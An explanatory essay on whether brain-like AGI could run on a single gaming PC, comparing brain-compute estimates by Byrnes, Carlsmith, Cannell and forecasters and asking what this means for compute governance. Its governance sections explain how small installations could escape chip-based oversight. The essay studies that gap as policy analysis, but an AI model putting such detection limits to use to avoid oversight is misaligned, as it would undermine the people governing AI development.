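# Brain-like AGI on very little compute, and what it would mean for controlling access to AI chips

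## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Most plans for governing advanced AI assume that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and control. AGI here means AI that can work out new fields and do original science at the level of a top human. A minority of researchers disagree about how many chips it would take. They think a program that learned the way the human brain does could run on a single gaming computer, and perhaps be trained entirely on one.

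The two pictures differ enormously in scale. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds computing equipment that draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares this with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. The chips in Colossus 2 have the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s. The H100 is a data-centre accelerator, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI work, and analysts measure stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". In mid-2024 the leading data centres had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card needs an 850-watt power supply. At 850 watts each,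 nearly one and a half million of these PCs would draw as much power as Colossus 2.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, has argued at length that a gaming PC could be enough for AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that the best gaming PC on sale in January 2023 would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he extended the guess to training. He added in a footnote that researchers would in practice use at least "ten H100s or whatever". That is probably the better figure to keep in mind, since ten H100s pose much the same problem for governance as one gaming card. Colossus 2 has about 147,000 times the computing power of ten H100s.

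### What brain-like AGI is, and three things it is not

Byrnes expects a system he calls brain-like AGI, which *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* defines as an algorithm "using similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". In his view, the brain has two parts. Large learning algorithms, especially in the cortex, start out more or less random and learn everything from experience, while older regions such as the brainstem contain evolved reflexes. A programmer would write the learning part as ordinary source code, though nobody has done so. The code would also include a reward function, a routine that scores how things are going and so determines what the system comes to want. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says that programmers can choose any reward function they like, but that nobody yet knows which one would make the system safe.

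Brain-like AGI would reproduce what the brain's neurons compute and ignore most of how they do it. People often confuse this with simulating the brain neuron by neuron, which would take far more compute. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a games console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful software copy of it struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, while copies that were merely good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Simulating every neuron is like making the faithful copy. Because brain-like AGI would leave out most of that detail, its builders would not need a complete theory of the brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes calls developing such a theory dramatically harder than learning enough to build the AGI.

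Brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense is software for the chips people already own. It doesn't require neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain in hardware by placing memory beside the circuits that calculate, as synapses do. If AGI did need such chips, the case for controlling hardware would arguably get stronger, since a new kind of chip would start out rare.

The last contrast is with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, which developers first train to predict text. Byrnes holds that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, much as the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing rather than by copying human games. He gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language created by children who had grown up without one. He says an LLM trained without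 any grammatical sentences would not produce any. The difference may be less clear in practice. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that builders could add far more imitation to a brain-like design than real brains use, and would do so to get results sooner.

In June 2025, Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would never reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than any human at nearly all mental work. The argument about hardware doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if LLMs in giant data centres reached ASI first, a person or an LLM could later find a method that needs much less compute.

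### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second. FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s a rate, like litres and litres per second. Training an AI means starting from random settings and adjusting them until it performs well, and the total compute this takes is measured in FLOP. Running the finished AI at human speed requires a computer with enough FLOP/s and enough memory.

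NVIDIA lists its GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card at 83 trillion FLOP/s, or 8.3 × 10¹³. Running nonstop for a year, the card would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training GPT-4, the LLM that OpenAI built mostly in 2022, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the Epoch estimate that Byrnes cites, so one card would have needed some 7,600 years to do it. People who say that frontier AI requires a data centre have this sort of calculation in mind.

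How fast an AI runs depends on how quickly the chip can fetch numbers from memory, as well as how quickly it can do arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes per second and a launch price of $1,599, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090*. It can therefore read its whole memory 42 times a second. An AI that filled the memory and had to read all of it at every step of thought could take at most 42 steps a second, however fast the chip did arithmetic. The H100 has over three times the memory and over three times the bandwidth, so an AI that filled its memory would also be limited to 42 steps a second.

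| | RTX 4090 (gaming card) | H100 (data-centre accelerator) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic, common in AI | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 × 10¹² bytes/s | 3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 700 W |

The 16-bit rates come from the rental marketplace Vast.ai's *RTX 4090* and from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*; the other H100 figures come from its maker, NVIDIA. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is slightly faster than the H100 at plain 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 is about six times faster at the lower-precision matrix multiplication that makes up most of a neural network's computation, and by that measure Colossus 2 equals nearly nine million RTX 4090s. Advertised rates need careful reading. NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit rate as 1,979 trillion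 operations a second, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. It also lists the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion "AI" operations a second, sixteen times the figure Byrnes uses for the same card.

### Why chips became the lever

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or limiting computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for it. AI's three technical inputs are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm without taking it from its owner, so a government that wants to restrict either has to stop every copy. A chip is easier to restrict because it is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time.

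Four properties make computing power convenient to govern. Large-scale AI work is *detectable* because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever has them can keep others from using them. Computing power is *quantifiable*, so regulators can set a numerical threshold and inspectors can check compliance. The *supply chain is concentrated*, with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

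Control over AI chips gives a government what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. For example, cloud companies could report large training runs, and states could keep an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, by whom and how fast, for instance by pooling chips in a joint project or by slowing everyone down. Enforcement could be built into the hardware, through physical limits on how many chips can be networked together or locks that let a risky training run start only when several parties consent.

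All of this deliberately covers only large installations. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean data-centre hardware, which excludes the RTX 4090, and the first safeguard they recommend is to exempt small-scale computing. They also list algorithmic progress among the things that could make the approach fail, so they need not dispute Byrnes's logic. Supporters and critics of compute governance disagree mostly about how much computing a dangerous AI will need.

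When that number falls, detectability declines the most. Epoch AI tracks sites with roughly 100 megawatts or more of computing power and acknowledges that smaller ones are harder to find. Ten H100s draw at most seven kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower. Concentration of supply is less affected, because Nvidia designs the gaming card as well as the accelerator.

### The argument in five premises

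Put in order, the case against relying on control of large chip stocks runs as follows.

1. Running an AGI at human speed takes modest compute, because the brain does the same work with modest compute.
2. Training one from scratch need not take much more.
3. People can find the algorithm, and a small group without a large data centre may be the one to do it.
4. Control of large chip stocks then misses most of those able to build AGI.
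5. So either control reaches down to ordinary hardware, or governments must control something other than hardware.

Byrnes accepts every step of the argument. Once the new method is known, he expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train ASI from scratch, and he thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it ran. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the older scenario of a small team with very little compute, goes further on premise 1. Byrnes quotes him as writing that he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995. Yudkowsky adds that getting fairly close might take a hundred years or a thousand. A limit that distant gives no one a reason to change policy now, so premise 1 matters for governance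 only when combined with some view about timing.

Many forecasters doubt premise 1. The median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that running human-parity AGI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, some 3,600 times what the RTX 4090 delivers. (Their test of human parity was easier than Byrnes's, and he suspects they had a scaled-up LLM in mind.) But about 300 H100s can deliver that much at the 16-bit rate, and that is only a five-thousandth of Colossus 2. So even someone who thinks Byrnes's estimate is more than a thousand times too low can expect AGI to run on hardware that a mid-sized company could buy.

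Some critics of premise 2 are more sympathetic to premise 1. Jacob Cannell, who also reasons from the brain, estimates that training would need around 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the family of chips that includes the RTX 4090 and the H100) because of memory limits. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. Byrnes puts the ratio at about 20 for a human engineer, who is raised for twenty years before starting work. The chain can hold without premise 2, though, because if running an AGI takes little compute, a stolen or published copy of one trained system would put AGI on ordinary machines even if training it took a lot.

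Premise 3 is the one people most often reject. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into ASI, which leaves no obvious role for a small group with a new idea. Another doubt, modelled on the views of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found a far better method by now. The critical commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that such a method may exist, but argues that early versions will be inefficient, so whoever has a huge cluster will use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, chip control would still constrain whoever gets there first, but would stop being effective later.

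One could also accept the first three premises but dispute premise 4. Larger clusters will run more capable AGIs, so controlling those clusters might still determine the balance of power, even if many people have weaker AGIs. Byrnes replies that the ability to make a new pandemic, for example, depends on absolute rather than relative capability, and that powerful actors may fail to use their advantage to protect everyone else.

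Byrnes accepts the choice in premise 5 but expects neither option to happen. He thinks ten H100s are almost impossible to track, and he calls regulating people who play with small models and publish the results "a hell of an ask". He puts his effort into technical alignment, the problem of what to write in the reward function.

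## How much computation and memory a brain uses

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is the only known system that can do a top scientist's work, so estimates of the compute needed to run AGI start from it. Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for a 2020 report to Open Philanthropy, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Twelve RTX 4090 graphics cards deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it would take twelve million to deliver 10²¹.

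Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computation that would be enough, which is easier to find than the minimum. He compares the task to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks gives a number that will work, but a more skilled builder might need far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce the signals they send each other. Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron, and a spike that arrives there makes the other neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The main sum is:

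synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that a neuron fires on average 0.1 to 1 times a second. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's contribution to a running total, but he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated.

- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

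Working out when each neuron fires also takes computation. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, there is enough computation to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations that tracks the ion channels in the cell's membrane, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that unnecessary. Learning is a significant source of uncertainty, but he thinks it plausibly fits in the same range, partly because the changes that store experience happen more slowly than spikes. The brain also has other signals, such as slower chemical ones and local electric fields. These may well matter to how people think, but because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, he doubts that they add much to the total.

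Assuming that single neurons are very complicated can give a much higher estimate. One group trained a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, and using a network like that for every neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith also notes that counting part by part like this can overstate the capacity of a manufactured computer. On balance, he finds the case for a figure below his range more compelling than the case for one above it.

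### Three other methods

The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried it on the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and put its work at 10⁹ calculations a second. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual output are higher, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one goes by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the neural-network estimates give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Neither is much of a guide to the rest of the brain, because the two retina estimates differ at least ten-thousandfold even though the retina is so well studied.

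Estimating from the visual cortex gives a narrower range but requires some guesswork. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network from about 2019, uses 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposed that true human-level recognition would take 100 times more and that this task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these two guesses "very made-up", and other choices give results as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

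The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases many bits, so with today's multiplier circuits, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain need not work by anything resembling FLOP, and in theory a computation can use very few erasures. But Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bounds this method suggests.

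The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, counted signals crossing synapses and estimated how much arithmetic supercomputers can do for the same amount of traffic, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano compared the brain's traffic with that of a V100, a data-centre GPU of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and thought the brain looked no better. Carlsmith had not vetted either figure. They differ by a factor of at least a hundred, so the same evidence about traffic could be used to justify matching a brain with either a single GPU or a small data centre.

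### From Carlsmith's sum to one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the mechanistic sum and lowers each term. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and from a calculation that rounds up several times. That calculation also treats every neuron as one of the cortex's large pyramidal cells, which have thousands of synapses each. He thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1, but uses both, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second.

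Byrnes assumes that each of these takes 1 FLOP, Carlsmith's lowest figure. He cites a published model of pyramidal cells in which neighbouring synapses form small clusters. In a simplified version, a cluster responds only if all ten of its synapses receive a spike at once, and the cell responds if any cluster does. This requires only AND and OR operations, which a chip can do with much less computation than a FLOP. Byrnes suspects that real synapses also do other things. The researcher known as Davidad has argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

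The upper end of Byrnes's range is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1.2 RTX 4090s. He regards even this as very conservative, because it ignores the difference between copying the brain's parts and doing the brain's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. If it instead simulated a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, tracking thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment, it would get the same answer with orders of magnitude more work. Byrnes also gives a more extreme example than the Super Nintendo emulators described earlier. A program that simulates old arcade games transistor by transistor could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer of 2011. For this reason he would cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he has no justification for that number.

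The calculator argument is convincing against estimates that include ion channels. It is weaker against an estimate that counts only 1 FLOP per spike, which already omits nearly all of the biology. Even the good-enough Super Nintendo emulators needed a processor about eight times as fast as the console's. But Byrnes's headline figure of 10¹⁴ does not depend on the extra factor of 100.

A more serious gap is that Byrnes's sum has no separate entry for the neurons themselves. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons that is 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 4 to 40 times Byrnes's total estimate of 10¹⁴, without counting any synapses. Byrnes would answer that a programmer who understood the algorithm need not represent individual neurons. He guesses that a future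 program might have one unit for each minicolumn, a group of about 100 closely connected cells in the cortex. He may be right, but this means 10¹⁴ is an upper bound only for people who already agree that a higher-level description of the brain will work.

Besides his 75% for a single RTX 4090 at human speed, Byrnes gives an 85% chance that the best gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough to run human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates are for about three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. That wait would be proportionally shorter if AGIs speed up the research, and longer if only a few people know how to build one. So even if Byrnes is right, the first AGI might need much more hardware than a gaming PC.

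### How much a brain remembers

Besides doing the arithmetic, a computer has to store the AGI's knowledge. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 GB of learned information. He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 LLM, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 GB with little loss, and that it would still contain 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of such things would then take up about 1 GB. He thinks it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB, which he thinks is, if anything, too high.

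The weak step is the guess that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much knowledge as a person. A commenter on the post objected that this nearly assumes the conclusion, because it presupposes that a 2022 LLM already had all the capacity that human-level language requires. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. Separate programs already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least decently, and he believes each would fit in under a gigabyte.

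If Byrnes is right, 10¹⁴ synapses hold only 10¹¹ bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. He thinks this is less strange than it looks, because synapses calculate as well as store information. A fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also clearly duplicates information, because each of its hundreds of thousands of small patches handles a tiny part of the view and has to learn separately how to find an edge. An image-recognition program learns this once and applies it across the whole image. But the visual areas make up only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes has no equally clear explanation for most of the rest.

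In June 2024 Byrnes replaced his 10 GB figure with "≲ 100 GB" because of Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory who had reportedly learned 9,000 or more books almost word for word. A commenter estimated a megabyte per book, or 9 GB in total. Byrnes thinks good compression could shrink that much ordinary English prose to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much else he retained.

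For a graphics card with the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, the change matters.

| Information stored | Time to read all of it at 10¹² bytes/s | Complete reads per second | RTX 4090s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 0.01 seconds | 100 | 1 |
| 100 GB | 0.1 seconds | 10 | 5 |
| 100 TB (one byte per synapse) | 100 seconds | 0.01 | about 4,200 |

Reading all 100 GB ten times a second might be enough. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell estimates that people think at a speed equivalent to about 10 tokens a second, a token being the word or piece of a word that an LLM produces at each step. An ordinary LLM reads all its parameters for every token, so ten reads a second would give it that pace. But 100 GB doesn't fit in one card's memory, so the card would have to keep fetching the rest from the PC's main memory over a much slower connection. Five cards would solve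 the problem if they did not have to exchange too much data, since each could read its own 20 GB fifty times a second.

Byrnes doubts that an AGI would need to read all its stored information several times a second. Someone can look at a painting and miss its resemblance to a drawing they saw at school, then see it at once when a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain checked its entire memory that often, they would have noticed the resemblance without the reminder. Most of what people know seems to go unused until a related thought brings it to mind, and a program could also leave information unread until something related comes up. It would need less bandwidth, but would still have to keep the information accessible.

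### Cannell's case for hundreds of GPUs

Cannell, who has a background in GPU programming, agrees that about 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that a GPU could not process them anywhere near its advertised speed.

A GPU reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, large grids in which every entry takes part in the calculation. The brain's wiring is sparse. Cannell says that even within a small region of cortex, at least nine in ten of the possible connections are missing. Fitting 10¹⁴ synapses into dense grids therefore takes 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, and the chip must process all of them at each step. At 100 steps a second, this comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. At the RTX 4090's 16-bit matrix rate, this would take about 600 cards.

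Cannell regards memory bandwidth as the true limit. A GPU can do a hundred to a thousand arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it runs near full speed only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. It can do this when it processes many inputs at once. But when it runs a single mind thinking one thought after another, it uses each connection's strength only once per fetch. Cannell estimates that this takes about one byte of bandwidth for every FLOP. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is 10¹⁴ bytes a second, the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

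Cannell replies to the 10 GB argument that shrinking a memory increases the computation needed to use it. A program that stores a three-dimensional scene as a small neural network has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. If it stores the scene as a large tree or look-up table, it can find the colour by reading a few entries. Cannell thinks the brain is like the large table and an LLM is like the small network. If so, a system can't fit a brain's worth of knowledge into a small space and also use as little computation as a brain does.

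At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 TB. A thousand H100s have 80 TB of memory, which roughly agrees with Cannell's figure of 1,000 GPUs for training. Another commenter on Byrnes's post, an engineer who designs chips for running AI models, got a similar number by assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. Updating every connection 1,000 times a second takes 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which 17 H100s could supply in theory. The engineer raised this to 48 cards to be realistic, but those have only 5% of the 68 TB of memory required. Meeting the memory requirement takes twenty times as many, or 960 cards, and the whole installation would cost perhaps $50 million.

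An organisation that could afford a thousand GPUs might be able to run hundreds of AGIs, which makes these numbers less reassuring for governance. If memory sets the size of the cluster, its arithmetic units will be mostly idle while it runs one mind. The cluster could use each number it fetches from memory for many copies of that mind at once, with few extra resources.

### Byrnes's replies and doubts

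Byrnes used GPT-3 to test whether the brain trades memory for calculation, using many synapses to save on arithmetic. If it does, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact LLM does. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 together take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, while a tenth of the cortex, working for the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, would use about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. By this count, GPT-3 gets ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain. Cannell recalculated with about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and concluded that the two were about equal. Cannell added that the brain's real advantage is that it learns language from roughly a hundredth of the data.

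Both calculations depend on treating a pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a human thought, so they can't settle much, but they shifted the argument towards learning. Byrnes had been treating a learner's spare capacity as waste. In his June 2024 corrections, he accepted that a learner needs much more capacity than it takes to store the knowledge it ends up with. It has to keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them.

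This concession weakens Byrnes's argument more than it would most people's, because he believes that a real AGI must keep learning for as long as it runs, so it can't discard the extra capacity after training. He answers that fewer than 1% of spikes involve updating unlikely ideas. An AGI could do the rest of its thinking with a compact copy of its current beliefs and consult the larger store only when something surprised it. That design is plausible, but the 1% is a guess, and Byrnes now lists memory bandwidth among the things that might prove "a huge constraint after all". He left his odds at 75% and 85%, having already lowered them a little before publication, when Cannell criticised a draft.

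He replied to the chip engineer that a programmer doesn't need to simulate one neuron for every real one. Existing models handle language, speech, images and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 TB. The engineer conceded that an AGI probably wouldn't need the full amount, and suggested loading specialised networks from storage as each task required them. He still did not believe that an RTX 4090 would be enough.

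Byrnes also set out how he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely way is that researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, make up for it with scale, and still haven't found it several years after the first AGI. The next most likely is a problem that he or everyone has overlooked. The third is that his memory argument is confused and the number of synapses determines how much memory is needed, so that an AGI would need 10 to 100 TB. He gives little weight to the possibility that people will build an AGI without noticing that most of it is unnecessary. Something similar happened with LLMs. Researchers combined a technique called attention with many other components until *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) showed that they could drop the others.

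The top item on his list is a doubt about whether people will find an efficient algorithm within three years. More neuroscience would not remove that doubt, because the brain can show that such an algorithm exists but not how soon anyone will find it.

### Why recent estimates are higher

Several estimates from 2025 and 2026 are well above Byrnes's. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with a central value of 10¹⁶, and puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes. Sharma takes the FLOP/s range from earlier reviews and offers it as a rough yardstick, so it adds little new evidence. The memory figure is based on one to ten bytes per synapse and is 10,000 times Byrnes's revised limit. It is an estimate of how much the synapses could store, while Byrnes was trying to estimate how much people have learned.

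*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a second method in the paper gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸. The first range assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, with every neuron firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest it physically can given the time it needs to recover from each spike. With Carlsmith's average rates of 0.1 to 1 times a second, the same formula gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which overlaps with Byrnes's range.

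Much of the disagreement about brains and computers comes from this term, how often a computer must update a synapse or neuron. Carlsmith and Byrnes count actual spikes, at most one a second for an average neuron. Cannell updates everything 100 times a second and the chip engineer 1,000 times. Brain emulations, which try to reproduce the internal workings of a real brain, typically update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. The highest of these rates is 100,000 times the lowest, whereas the range for the number of synapses is only a factor of ten.

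Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a human brain, with constant updates and with updates only when a spike arrives at a synapse. Constant updates would require a large cluster even with very simple neurons, and they cite a human-scale model from 2024 that ran on 14,000 GPUs. Updating only when spikes arrive reduced the requirement by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that very little is known about how much computation is needed. The best-known earlier survey of brain emulation, from 2008, gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail matters. Their own estimates also leave out long-term learning, so the emulated brain could not form new memories.

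For brain-like AGI, counting spikes seems the fairer method, since a programmer who understood the algorithm would have no reason to keep updating silent synapses. But Cannell's point about hardware still applies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that little GPU software supports computing spike by spike, that the savings can shrink in large and busy networks, and that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-scale simulations more than arithmetic does. At one byte per operation, an RTX 4090 could handle about 10¹² scattered operations a second, a hundredth of Byrnes's upper bound. One card is enough only if someone can rewrite the brain's scattered operations in a form that GPUs run efficiently, or if the calculator argument really does reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100.

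Over the past two decades, chips' peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while their memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 every two years. If both trends held for the ten years to 2033, a chip's arithmetic would be about 240 times as fast and its bandwidth about ten times as great. Hardware progress therefore supports Byrnes's 85% claim about the gaming PC of 2033 much less if Cannell is right that memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

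### Old home computers, forecasters and the energy limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate is the lowest. In addition to his claim about a 1995 home computer, he has suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent program for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes could find no written argument for either claim. A critic of the 286 claim pointed out that the chip couldn't do even a few operations on each pixel of a live video feed. The 286 can use at most 16 MB of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a person needs to know about the world, and it is too slow to work out that knowledge again each time it is needed.

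In 2018 Christiano gave a more careful reason for considering figures below the brain's own. He observed that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's rough check supports this: a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Human brains are surely better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much. Christiano thinks it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow would outdo people at science if it were designed for it. This doesn't show that an AGI could run on a 286, but it does mean that an AGI may not need to match the brain.

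Forecasters on Metaculus give higher estimates than Byrnes, though their median fell from 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figure Byrnes quoted in 2023, to 9.9 × 10¹⁶ by autumn 2025. By then, 127 people had answered the question, which was posted in 2019 and asks how much computing power it takes to match the human mind. Under the terms in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), the system must work at a speed comparable to human thought, and it may be a brain emulation, a program that passes a strong Turing test or one that otherwise reaches human parity. The question closes in 2075 and requires a published estimate accurate to within a factor of five. A forecaster who expects the first success to be an emulation could give a high number and still agree with Byrnes about brain-like AGI.

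Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the question, also argued for high numbers from the physics of energy. He expects that evolution has brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Assuming today's multiplier circuits, the limit for a 20-watt brain is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A hundredth of that is 10¹⁷, close to the forecasters' median. Byrnes objects that energy use is a poor guide to computation. A nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a signal, without computing anything. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum. If the brain were near the limit, every spike would have to represent millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, which he finds incredible.

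Yudkowsky and Cannell have used the same limit to argue about how much more efficient than the brain an AGI could be. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, and concludes that an AGI could be far more efficient. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell replies that a synapse does something like an analogue multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that Yudkowsky neglects the energy needed to move signals around. Part of their disagreement is about units. Sharma's central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is about 700,000 times below the limit if a FLOP erases one bit, but only about 1,000 times below it if the FLOP is done with the circuits that computers actually use.

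A computer can use more power than a brain, so none of this determines how many graphics cards an AGI needs. Byrnes calculates that a chip using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

### The estimates in graphics cards

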